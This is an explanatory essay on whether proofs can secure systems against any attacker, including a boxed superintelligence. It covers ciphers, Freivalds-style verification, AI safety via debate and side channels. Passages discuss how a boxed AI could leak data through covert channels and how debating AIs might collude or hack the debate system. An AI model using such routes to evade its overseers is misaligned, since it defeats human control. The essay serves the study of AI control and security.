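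Yudkowsky would add that whoever relies on the defence bears the burden of proof. Security engineers presume that a new design is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack, even if they have no evidence of a particular flaw. For a cipher, though, the years of expert analysis that Schneier recommends can overcome the presumption. If no amount of testing by humans could count in favour of a box for a superintelligence, the presumption is being treated as a conclusion, and Barnett and his co-authors have reason to object. Testing is not the only possible evidence, however. One useful system with a proof that covered every attack would refute both the claim that such security is impossible and the claim that nobody could know they had it.

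## Can a proof rule out every attack, however clever the attacker?

For some systems, a proof can rule out every attack, however clever the attacker. Suppose you ask an opponent to write down "heads" or "tails", and only then toss a fair coin. The opponent will be right half the time. Even if it knows all of physics and psychology, nothing it knows when it writes its answer is connected with how the coin will land. However intelligent it is, its chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

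This argument covers every method of guessing without naming one. In logic, this is called quantifying over all strategies. The argument begins with "take any strategy" and then uses only a fact that is true of all of them, that the guess comes before the toss. A forbidden list gives no such assurance. Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, points out that the adversary acts after the designer has finished, so it makes little sense to assume that it will follow a particular strategy. Cryptographers instead state what the adversary can do and let it use those abilities in any way it likes.

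Adding parts to a system does not replace such an argument and can make matters worse, as with Coral's seven keys. Yudkowsky gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, which used a series of wheels to replace each letter with another. Its designers added a reflector that sent every letter back through the wheels. As a result, the machine could never encrypt a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful. Cryptographers prefer ciphers simple enough to reason about mathematically, and they have a complete proof for the one-time pad.

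### The one-time pad

Shannon published the proof in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). According to the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015), his work on ciphers came before his information theory, and both grew out of a confidential report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a four-letter order. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and share a key of four letters chosen at random, KDWP. Alice adds the key to the message letter by letter, going back to A after Z, so that STAY becomes CWWN. Bob subtracts the key to recover the order.

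Eve intercepts CWWN and tries all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible keys. The key KDWP gives STAY, XLSJ gives FLEE, and every other four-letter string also appears under exactly one key. She ends up with a list of every four-letter string, which she could have written out without intercepting anything.

Shannon's name for this property is perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if, for every message m and every ciphertext c,

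P(message = m | ciphertext = c) = P(message = m).

The left side is the probability that Eve should give to m after seeing the ciphertext, and the right side is the probability she gave it before. Suppose she thought beforehand that the order was STAY with probability 0.7 and FLEE with probability 0.3. Each order turns into CWWN under one key out of 456,976, and all keys are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of STAY is now

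(0.7 × 1/456,976) / (0.7 × 1/456,976 + 0.3 × 1/456,976) = 0.7.

The key's probability cancels out for any message length and any beliefs Eve starts with. A superintelligence might start with better beliefs, perhaps because it knows the general who gives the orders. It could then guess the order correctly most of the time, but the ciphertext would not have helped.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. If Alice had shifted every letter by the same amount, say ten places, STAY would have become CDKI. There are only 26 such keys, and none of them turns CDKI into FLEE, because FLEE ends in a double letter and CDKI does not. Eve could therefore rule out FLEE, and by trying all 26 keys she could rule out nearly every other message.

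The proof needs the following to be true:

- Alice and Bob choose the key at random, with every key equally likely.
- Nobody else learns the key.
- They use it for only one message. (Spies who reused their pads had their messages read.)
- Eve sees the ciphertext and nothing else that depends on the message or the key.

None of these is a limit on Eve's intelligence. However, the theorem concerns only the content of the message. Eve still learns that somebody sent four letters, and she can alter them. If she guesses that the order is STAY, she can work out the difference between STAY and FLEE, add it to the ciphertext and send Bob the result, POAT, which he will decrypt as FLEE. She has then changed the order without learning the key or breaking perfect secrecy. Alice needs some other protection against that, such as the authentication code she used earlier.

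### Checking the work of an untrusted genius

People who build a very capable AI will mostly want answers from it, and secrecy is of little use for that. They need to know whether the answers are right, even if they could not have found them themselves. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check one kind of answer with much less work than it takes to produce it.

The problem is to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, which are square tables of numbers. Each of the n² entries in the product is a sum of n products, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion when n is 10,000. The fastest known method still takes time roughly proportional to n^2.37. Suppose an untrusted machine returns a matrix C as its answer for AB.

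The checker tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones. The checker then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this product, A(Br), with Cr. If they differ, the claim is false. This takes only three multiplications of a table by a column, or about 3n² steps (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). With 10,000 rows, that is 300 million steps.

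Here is a small case. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The machine changes the last number and claims (19, 22) and (43, 51). Two coins can land in four ways:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | lie missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | lie missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | lie caught |
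| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | lie caught |

The lie passes half the time. One might expect a cleverer liar to do better, perhaps by spreading errors over the table so that they cancel out. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, gives a short proof that no liar can. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If the claim is false, D has at least one entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. The lie passes only if every row of Dr comes to zero, including row i, which comes to

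d × rⱼ + s,

where s depends on the other coins and the other errors in that row. Imagine tossing coin j last. By then s has a fixed value, and the total will be s if the coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These are different numbers, so at most one of them is zero, and the lie passes with probability at most 1/2.

The proof doesn't depend on what the errors are or why the machine chose them. A true claim always passes, and each time the checker repeats the test with new coin flips, the chance of missing a false claim halves. After 40 rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, which is below one in 10¹². With 10,000 rows, all 40 rounds take about 12 billion steps, roughly an eightieth of the work of multiplying the tables in the ordinary way.

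The assumptions are again few:

- The coins are fair, and independent of one another.
- The machine cannot learn how they will land before it commits itself to C.
- The checker does the arithmetic correctly, with the tables A and B that he or she actually cares about.

The coins must stay secret, because a machine that knew all 40 columns in advance could find a false table that passes every round, as long as the table has more than 40 columns. It would only need to choose one row of errors that satisfies 40 equations, and with at least 41 unknowns there is always a nonzero solution.

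The test also limits what a boxed AI can do with its output, where it might otherwise hide a persuasive message or malicious code. Two matrices have only one product, so a machine that has to pass the test has no control over what its answer contains, only over whether and perhaps when to give it. Most questions people would like to ask leave the machine more choice. A request for a cancer drug, for example, has many correct answers, so a machine could pick the one that suited it.

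### From matrices to interactive proofs

Freivalds's checker asks the machine for one table and then works alone. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied what a checker could learn by asking further questions. Beame traces the idea to László Babai and to the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier limited to polynomial time, meaning that the verifier's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The verifier may toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, whatever its strategy, may convince the verifier of a false one except with a small probability.

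Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, showed that a verifier can check in this way exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it took far longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position in Go, played on a board of any size with a limit on the number of moves. Even a verifier who played Go very badly would be very unlikely to accept a false claim from a perfect player.

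The method relies on polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If a prover lies about a polynomial of degree 100, and the verifier tests it at one of a billion points, chosen at random, the verifier misses the lie with probability at most one in ten million. The online note *Freivalds’ Algorithm* (2024) describes a second form of Freivalds's test based on the same fact. The checker picks one random number r and uses the column 1, r, r² and so on, instead of tossing n coins.

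### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a similar idea to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million and Bob says she is lying. Alice must then say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range for about 20 rounds until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. With perfect players and a judge who has polynomial time, debates can settle the same class of questions as Shamir's interactive proofs.

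Irving and his co-authors call these results "analogies only". Their proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say experiments must show whether this holds for human judges. Judges may prefer whatever they already believe, or fail to follow the argument. A debater that is much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

The two debaters must also want to beat each other. Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences would, because they could probably find ways to cooperate at the humans' expense. Irving and his co-authors mention one way, in which Alice might hack the system that runs the debate so that both debaters win forever. They reply that Bob could win by reporting the hack. But Bob has no reason to report a hack that gives him everything he wants, unless the judge rewards him before the hack takes effect.

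Later work has reduced the labour that debate requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave protocols in which the honest side wins more often on average even when its computing time is limited. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) showed that the number of bits of the debate a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's size. These theorems concern well-defined judges, so they do not establish how easily a person can be misled.

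Using one AI and Shamir's method would be simpler, but the method doesn't work with a human judge. The verifier in Shamir's proof has to translate the whole question into polynomials, and nobody can do this with human judgment, because we can ask a person questions and hear the answers but have no formula that produces them. Computer scientists call a black box like this an oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that Shamir's equality fails for almost all oracles. Debate still works when an oracle is added, which is a reason to use a second AI.

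Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed how to use one prover if the task is robust, meaning that the outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. Suppose an AI reports 10,000 human judgments, and the outcome would change only if more than 5 per cent were false. An AI that falsified that many would have about a one in 28,000 chance of passing 200 random checks. In the actual protocols, later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover must first commit to its answers by sending short checksums of them. Some of these protocols are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. Others are more efficient but are secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, and so depend on hardness assumptions.

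Chen and her co-authors argue that human judgment is error-prone, so a sensible procedure should not depend on a few answers. This kind of robustness is hard to achieve when the prover may be hostile. Their example is a long legal contract that nobody has time to read in full. A hostile author needs to slip in only one bad clause, and a random sample of 200 clauses out of 10,000 would miss it 98 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that other researchers had already proved that no robust protocol can work for every task, because some outcomes depend on every answer being right.

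### One server, written twice

Matrix products and four-letter orders are mathematical objects, but most security failures occur in software. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Thomas Dullien showed that a proof against all attackers is also possible for a program, though a very small one.

His program is a server that keeps secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers, and the server stores the pair. When someone later sends the same password, the server prints the secret and removes the pair. It can hold 5,000 pairs. The defender stores a random pair, and the attacker tries to get its secret by sending any messages they like before and after it is stored. If the server works as intended, the attacker can only guess, and their probability of success after n messages is at most n/2³².

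Dullien then allows the attacker, once and at any moment, to freeze the server, change any one bit in its main memory, and let it continue. He deliberately makes the attacker unrealistically strong, because a server that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

Changing a bit can put the memory into a state that the programmer never intended. The server keeps applying its normal instructions to that state. Each message from the attacker now sets off one of those instructions, so the attacker is in effect writing a program for a computer that nobody meant to build. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine and defines an exploit as a program for it that violates one of the system's security properties.

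He wrote the server in two ways. One version keeps its pairs in a linked list, a common arrangement in which each entry has three cells: a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker first stores and withdraws a few pairs until one of their own entries lies directly before the defender's, in cells 6 to 8, and another of their entries holds its address, 6. Then they change the last bit of that address, which turns 6 into 7. From now on the server reads the entry one cell too late:

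| Cell | Contents | Intended reading | Reading after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | attacker's password | password | skipped |
| 7 | attacker's secret | secret | password |
| 8 | address of the next entry | address | secret |
| 9 | defender's password | password | address |
| 10 | defender's secret | secret | not part of this entry |

The attacker sends their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match in cell 7, prints the contents of cell 8 and marks the entry as free by writing the address of the next free entry, 12, into cell 9, where it expects an address. Cell 9 held the defender's password, so that password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret.

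The other version stores the pairs side by side in one array, with no addresses in its main memory, and searches from the beginning every time. This is slower, but Dullien proved that changing a bit hardly helps the attacker, because an attacker who can't change a bit could achieve the same results by sending some extra messages.

An attacker who changes a bit in a pair they stored themselves could instead have withdrawn the pair and stored the altered one. The server puts new pairs into the first empty slot, so the attacker might first have to fill up to 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and empty them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 messages. If the attacker changes a bit of the defender's password, they know the new password no better than the old one. Changing the defender's secret does not reveal it. A changed bit can also produce two states that the programmer did not intend: two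 pairs with the same password, or a password with an empty secret. Dullien shows that an attacker who cannot change bits could also obtain everything the server prints from those states.

The attacker's chance is therefore at most about (n + 10,000)/2³². Being able to change a bit adds at most about one chance in 430,000, for any sequence of messages and any choice of bit. The linked list has no such proof, because the attack above is a counterexample.

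The proof depends on a longer list of assumptions than Shannon's or Freivalds's:

- The attacker changes only one bit, once.
- The attacker cannot change the program, or the seven cells (the registers) in which the server does its immediate calculations.
- The server is secure when nobody changes a bit. Dullien assumes this rather than proving it.
- Two statements about the states the memory can reach are true. Dullien leaves readers to check them against the program, which is 45 lines long.
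- The defender stores a pair and never withdraws it.

Each of these assumptions matters. An attacker who could change a register could send the password for their own pair, wait until the server had found the pair and put its address in a register, and then change one bit of that address. The server would then print somebody else's secret. The assumption that the defender never withdraws a pair matters because the program erases only the password when a user withdraws a pair, and leaves the secret in memory until a new pair takes the slot. An attacker who changes one bit of the erased password knows the resulting password and can use it to collect the old secret. This does not contradict Dullien's theorem, since nobody in his model withdraws the defender's pair unless the attacker has already guessed the password, but users of a real service would withdraw their secrets all the time.

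Dullien does not claim that ordinary software could have such proofs. He thinks complexity helps the attacker and a program that nobody can exploit is the exception, and he lists several flaws that most experts had thought harmless until somebody exploited them. He also uses the two servers to criticise defences that block only one way of attacking. Control-flow integrity, a popular defence, prevents attackers from making a program run its instructions in an order that its author did not intend. The attack on the linked list never does this, so even a perfect version of the defence would not have stopped it. Dullien compares such measures to banning one idiom in a programming language. The attacker has to find another way to write the same thing, but only once, and can then reuse it against the same target.

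### What the defender has to get right

None of these proofs required the defender to imagine the attacks. Dullien did not have to list the sequences of messages an attacker could send to the array version, and Freivalds did not have to list the ways of falsifying a table. They did have to describe correctly who knows what, when they know it, and what each side can touch. A mistake in that description leaves the system open to attack even though the proof is valid.

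A description is still much easier to examine than all possible attacks, because it is finite and other people can go through it line by line, as with the withdrawn secrets in Dullien's server. Yudkowsky similarly argues that when a formal proposal in AI safety is precise, a critic can show what is wrong with it in a way that compels agreement, and its author cannot reply that he meant something else.

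Some of the assumptions are safer than others against a more capable opponent. Some concern only what the defender does, such as tossing the coins after the machine has answered, or destroying a key after using it. If the opponent cannot interfere with these steps, its intelligence makes no difference. Other assumptions limit what the opponent can reach, for example that it can change one bit of memory but no registers. These are also claims about what is impossible, and the proof assumes them without establishing them. A cleverer opponent might find a way to change a second bit, so the defender needs separate grounds for believing that it can't.

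This narrows the claim that security against a superintelligence is unobtainable. A person who runs Freivalds's test properly can know that even a superintelligence has almost no chance of passing off a wrong matrix product as correct. But the test does not show that the computer producing the answer is safe to switch on. Proving that would require a model that included the hardware, the network and the staff, and nobody has a mathematical description of people precise enough to prove what they will do when a superintelligence talks to them.

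## How are proven or isolated systems broken anyway?

Yudkowsky imagines a builder whose computer will perform a dangerous action, once, if somebody sends the right password. The builder has proved that the program cannot act without the password and can only reply "Yep" or "Nope", and has inspected the chip's transistors under a microscope to make sure the proof applies to the chip. The machine has its own generator and sits in a fortress, in a room that takes 12 keys to open and has a single network cable leading out. Anyone who breaks through the walls sets off explosives that destroy the machine. The password is 20 random characters long, and the only person who knows it has bodyguards day and night.

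An attacker at the other end of the cable can still work out the password, because the machine takes longer to reject some wrong guesses than others. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the first character is right, it goes on to the second, so the rejection arrives very slightly later.

### Guessing one character at a time

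If each character of a 20-character password is one byte, with 256 possible values, there are 256²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible passwords. An attacker who learns only whether the whole guess is right has almost no chance of guessing the password. An attacker who can tell when the first character is right needs at most 256 guesses to find it, then at most 256 for the second, and so on, for a maximum of 256 × 20 = 5,120 guesses. For a password of n bytes, leaking whether each character is right reduces the maximum number of guesses from 256ⁿ to 256 × n.

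Delays on the internet vary far more than the time it takes to compare two characters, but random delays average out if the attacker repeats each guess. Even with a million repetitions of each guess, the total is about 5 billion attempts, a 10-digit number instead of a 49-digit one. A limit of one attempt per second would help more, since 5 billion attempts would then take about 160 years. The proper fix is a constant-time comparison, which checks all 20 characters even if an early one is wrong and replies only at the end.

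The builder's proof was valid, but it established only which replies the machine can send. The builder needed to prove that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the password until somebody enters it. Let O(p, g) stand for everything an outsider observes when the password is p and the guess is g. The requirement is that

O(p, g) = O(q, g)

for all passwords p and q, and every guess g that is neither of them. If O includes only the text of the reply, the builder's program meets the requirement, because both sides are "Nope". If O also includes the time of the reply, the program fails and the constant-time version passes. The formula doesn't help anyone decide what else O should include.

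A side channel is a route that the designer did not count as output, such as the timing of a reply. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a door keypad with the paint worn off the 0, 1, 5 and 8. If the code has four digits and uses each of these once, a thief has 24 codes to try instead of 10,000.

Real timing attacks use the same idea as the attack on the fortress. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to calculate with a secret key can reveal the key. One common method of calculation does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the key's binary digits. In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server over a local network. Many people had thought web servers were safe because they do so many things at once that the timing differences would be lost.

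Constant-time code prevents most such attacks, but whether it runs in constant time depends on the processor. The programmers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had carefully written its secret-key calculations to take constant time. Yarom, Genkin and Heninger, in *CacheBleed*, still recovered secret keys by running another program on the same Intel processor and observing 16,000 operations. They measured tiny delays that occurred when both programs needed the same part of the processor's fast memory. Neither the programmers nor Intel had broken a promise. Yan (2025), in *Software-Hardware Contract for Side Channel Defenses*, describes a processor's instruction set as a contract about correct results, which do not include how long an instruction takes.

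### Programs that leak on purpose

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a program written to leak data, unlike the program in the fortress, which leaks by accident. A customer gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote, perhaps to calculate a tax bill, and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to its author. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

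The program could write the data to a file, or hide it in legitimate output such as the invoice for its services. It could also signal to another program by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which makes the machine speed up and slow down. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for this last kind of route, which nobody meant to carry information. Even a very slow covert channel can do harm. At one bit per second, a program could send a 20-character password in under three minutes.

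Lampson proposed controlling what the program can put into each channel, for example by making it use the same amount of processor time whatever it is doing. He accepted that this could be inefficient. It also works only for channels that somebody has noticed.

A boxed AI would be in the same position as Lampson's program, and it might also know more about the hardware than its keepers do. Yudkowsky mentions that a computer can transmit on mobile phone frequencies just by using its memory in certain patterns.

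### Keys used twice

Even the one-time pad, which no eavesdropper can break if people use it correctly, has failed in practice. Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their telegrams with one-time pads during the Second World War. Early in 1942, when the German army was near Moscow, the makers of the pads printed about 35,000 pages of key twice and bound the copies into different pads. American codebreakers noticed the repetition in 1943. They eventually read all or part of about 3,000 telegrams in a project later known as VENONA.

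Alice's four-letter orders show why repetition is fatal. Her key, KDWP, turned STAY into CWWN. If she uses it again to send FLEE, she transmits POAT. Eve subtracts POAT from CWWN, letter by letter, and the key cancels out:

(STAY + key) − (FLEE + key) = STAY − FLEE = NIWU.

Eve can now check her guesses. If the first order was STAY, the second must have been FLEE, which makes sense. She can reject HOLD because it would make the second order UGPJ. VENONA took years because Soviet clerks had replaced the words with numbers from a codebook before encrypting the messages.

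Shannon's theorem was never in doubt, but it requires that no key be used twice, and that condition was not met. The condition depends only on the defender, and it failed without any interference from an opponent. An embassy clerk who used each page of key once and then burned it had followed the rules, and could not have known that a clerk elsewhere held the same page.

Wi-Fi had a related flaw until 2017, despite two sets of security proofs. Its usual protection, WPA2, begins with a four-message handshake in which a phone and a router agree on a new key. The phone then encrypts each packet using the key and a counter, which starts at zero and rises by one each time. If the phone uses a counter value twice with the same key, the encryption repeats, as it did with the Soviet pads. Researchers published a proof in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret, even if an attacker alters and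 replays messages. Others had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats.

Vanhoef and Piessens found in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that the handshake itself could make the counter repeat. If the router receives no reply to its third message, it sends the message again, and the phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero. An attacker can cause this by blocking the phone's reply. Both sets of proofs remained correct, because the attacker never learns the key and the encryption proofs had assumed that the counter would not repeat. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the two parts separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two combined.

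Green thought this was because the work is so hard, since the number of cases grows exponentially as a protocol gains parts and WPA2 was near the limit of what people can reason about. A reader replied that combining the proofs would have been easy, and that the standards committee would have found the flaw if it had demanded a proof before approval. Later events partly support both views. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both the fix they had proposed and the slightly different one the committee had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to include the attack, working from a standard more than 3,000 pages long. The attack appeared in the model when they left out the fixes, and they proved that some of the later fixes prevent it. The model had to include a power-saving sleep mode,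 which looks irrelevant to security but had turned out to affect it.

### Bugs around verified software

The proofs about WPA2 covered its design, but some programmers go further and prove that their code does what its specification says. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or arrive late.

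Fonseca and his co-authors found 16 bugs in the verified systems. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, a thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, but found none. The public bug reports of four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

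Many of the bugs came from simple misunderstandings. Verdi's server was written as if the network would always deliver a request in one piece, and it crashed when that didn't happen. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside a customer's data, much like the dealership's web page. One bug was in code generated from the verified part. The proof did not cover memory use, and one function gave the right answer but used more memory for each missing entry, so it crashed when one computer was more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

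The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which reported that the code was correct if the theorem prover crashed, even if the code asserted something false. Another bug made the prover crash. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops it from carrying out a request twice, and the altered version still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this.

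### What seL4 assumes

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code. The proof rules out crashes, stack overflows and several other common faults in the kernel. At a hacking conference in 2021, visitors could try to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

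The project also publishes a list of the conditions under which the proofs hold. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main ones are:

- About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The low-level code manages the processor's caches properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
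- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The project acknowledges that the last of these is false. The proof covers information that one program might leave in the kernel's memory for another to find, but not information passed through timing. In the part of the proof about how the kernel accesses its own memory, readers have to trust that the developers thought of all the necessary conditions.

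In November 2012, Murray and others finished a proof that the seL4 kernel can prevent unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned that the proof might miss a part of the processor that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear when it switches programs, and gave the example of a hypothetical future version of seL4 for a different processor. Within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the same processor they had used for the proof (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018, *BP*).

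Other gaps were more surprising. Most models of a computer assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but Rowhammer attacks access some cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change too. Models also commonly left out the work that processors do in advance by guessing which instructions will come next. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the traces of this work. Murray and van Oorschot give a two-line program and explain that somebody could have proved, in a reasonable model, that it affects only certain parts of the processor's cache. The conclusion would have been wrong on many real processors.

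### A radio that nobody designed

Missing assumptions can matter even without an attacker. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the usual timing components. A computer set electronic switches to connect ten transistors in many different ways, tested each physical circuit, and bred new ones from those that scored best. Circuits scored higher for a frequency near the target of 25,000 cycles per second and also for a strong output, even if it was only noise, because circuits rarely begin to oscillate by chance.

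Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Another circuit worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the instrument that measured them.

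The circuits had no goals and no knowledge of radio. They came from optimisation pressure, the systematic selection of some outcome, which reaches rare arrangements that chance would not. The selection process kept any physical effect that raised the score, including effects the experimenters had not thought of. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because simulated circuits can respond only to influences that the programmer has included. A formal proof has the same limitation. The experiment is evidence that a search with no intelligence can find physical routes its designers overlooked. It is not an example of a defence failing, because nobody had claimed that the circuits were isolated from radio waves, and the scoring rule rewarded any strong signal.

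### Are the proofs worth having?

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts still disagree about how practical such proofs are. The cases could support the view that such proofs are of little use. A proof applies to a model, and only observation can show whether a real machine resembles the model. Proofs about software also rest on far more assumptions than proofs in mathematics, and customers seldom read them. In 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable", although the project's website explains that the proofs do not guarantee this.

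However, nobody in these cases refuted a theorem. The attack on Wi-Fi did not reveal the key that the handshake was supposed to protect, and the search through three verified systems found no mistakes in their protocols. Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that one programming mistake can break ordinary software, whereas verified code fails in a way the proof should prevent only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide the first. The remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines at the edges of the systems, which other people could then test. The team's own testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

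So the proofs held, and the failures came from the assumptions, only some of which had been stated. The rule against reusing a pad was explicit, and so was the condition on the Wi-Fi counter, although nobody had checked whether the handshake met it. But the builder of the fortress had never thought about timing, and few people before Rowhammer would have thought to write down that memory cells do not disturb their neighbours. Unstated assumptions like these are hard to find because the model leaves them out. Having few assumptions helps the defender only if the defender examines them at least as well as the attacker does.

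### Can a list of assumptions be complete?

seL4's developers call their list exhaustive, and in one sense it can be. A machine-checked proof uses only the premises that somebody has entered, so anyone can print them all. The premise that the hardware behaves as the model predicts covers Rowhammer, Spectre and every fault that nobody has yet discovered. But it is complete only because it is so broad. To check it, a defender would need a second list, of all the ways in which hardware can depart from the model, and nobody knows how to tell when that list is finished. If the opponent is strongly uncontainable, it may use an entry that the defender would not recognise even after seeing it. There is a similar difficulty with the specification. As Heiser points out, nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal.

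Researchers can still turn some assumptions into theorems. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) extends proofs down to the circuit level so that they cover timing leaks. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on "time protection", which would stop one program from measuring how quickly memory responds to learn what another has done. These more detailed models have assumptions of their own. A circuit with perfectly regular timing may still use more power for some calculations than for others. Cloudflare notes that adding 64 to 127 takes more energy than adding 64 to 64, because more binary digits change.

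A defender can sometimes close a channel without knowing every cause of the leak. Suppose that a separate, very simple device holds each of the fortress's replies and releases it exactly one second after the question arrived. If the computer always finishes within the second, the timing of the replies reveals nothing about the password, whether the variation came from the comparison, the cache or some feature of the chip that nobody has noticed. The defender now needs to list only the ways information can leave the room, rather than everything that can happen inside the computer. That list is much shorter, but it includes more than the cable, because radio waves can pass through walls.

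## What have AI attackers found in systems that experts believed secure?

Most everyday encryption relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and has no proof of security like Shannon's for the one-time pad. Until recently, only people had attacked those problems. In 2026, AI systems attacked them too and found weaknesses that years of expert review had missed, although none of the published weaknesses lets anyone read today's encrypted traffic.

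### What a hardness assumption claims

Designers build a cipher on a problem such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and then try to prove that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve the problem. If the proof is right and the problem is hard, the cipher is safe from every attacker who sees only what the proof allows. The remaining doubt is about the assumption, which says roughly:

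for every method that takes fewer than T steps, the chance of solving a randomly chosen case is negligible.

A proof that a problem is hard would cover all methods of solving it, as Freivalds's proof covers all liars, but nobody has proved this for any problem that everyday encryption uses. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that complexity theorists lacked the tools to prove such problems hard, so they had to assume they were. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

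Years of failed attacks on a hardness assumption are evidence only about the methods people thought of. How far that evidence applies to a new attacker depends on how many people tried, how hard they tried, and whether the new attacker thinks of the same methods. For some problems, few people have tried.

The risk is also greater for public-key encryption than for symmetric ciphers. Public-key encryption lets people who have never met agree on a secret. It needs a calculation that anyone can do easily but only the holder of the private key can easily reverse. Mathematicians have found only a handful of structures that allow this, and any structure that gives the key's owner a shortcut might give an attacker one too. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides already share a key, need no such shortcut, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

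### HAWK and the overlooked symmetry

A large enough quantum computer would break most of the public-key methods now in use, so the American standards agency NIST has been collecting replacements. One candidate was HAWK, a method for signing messages so that others can check who wrote them. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

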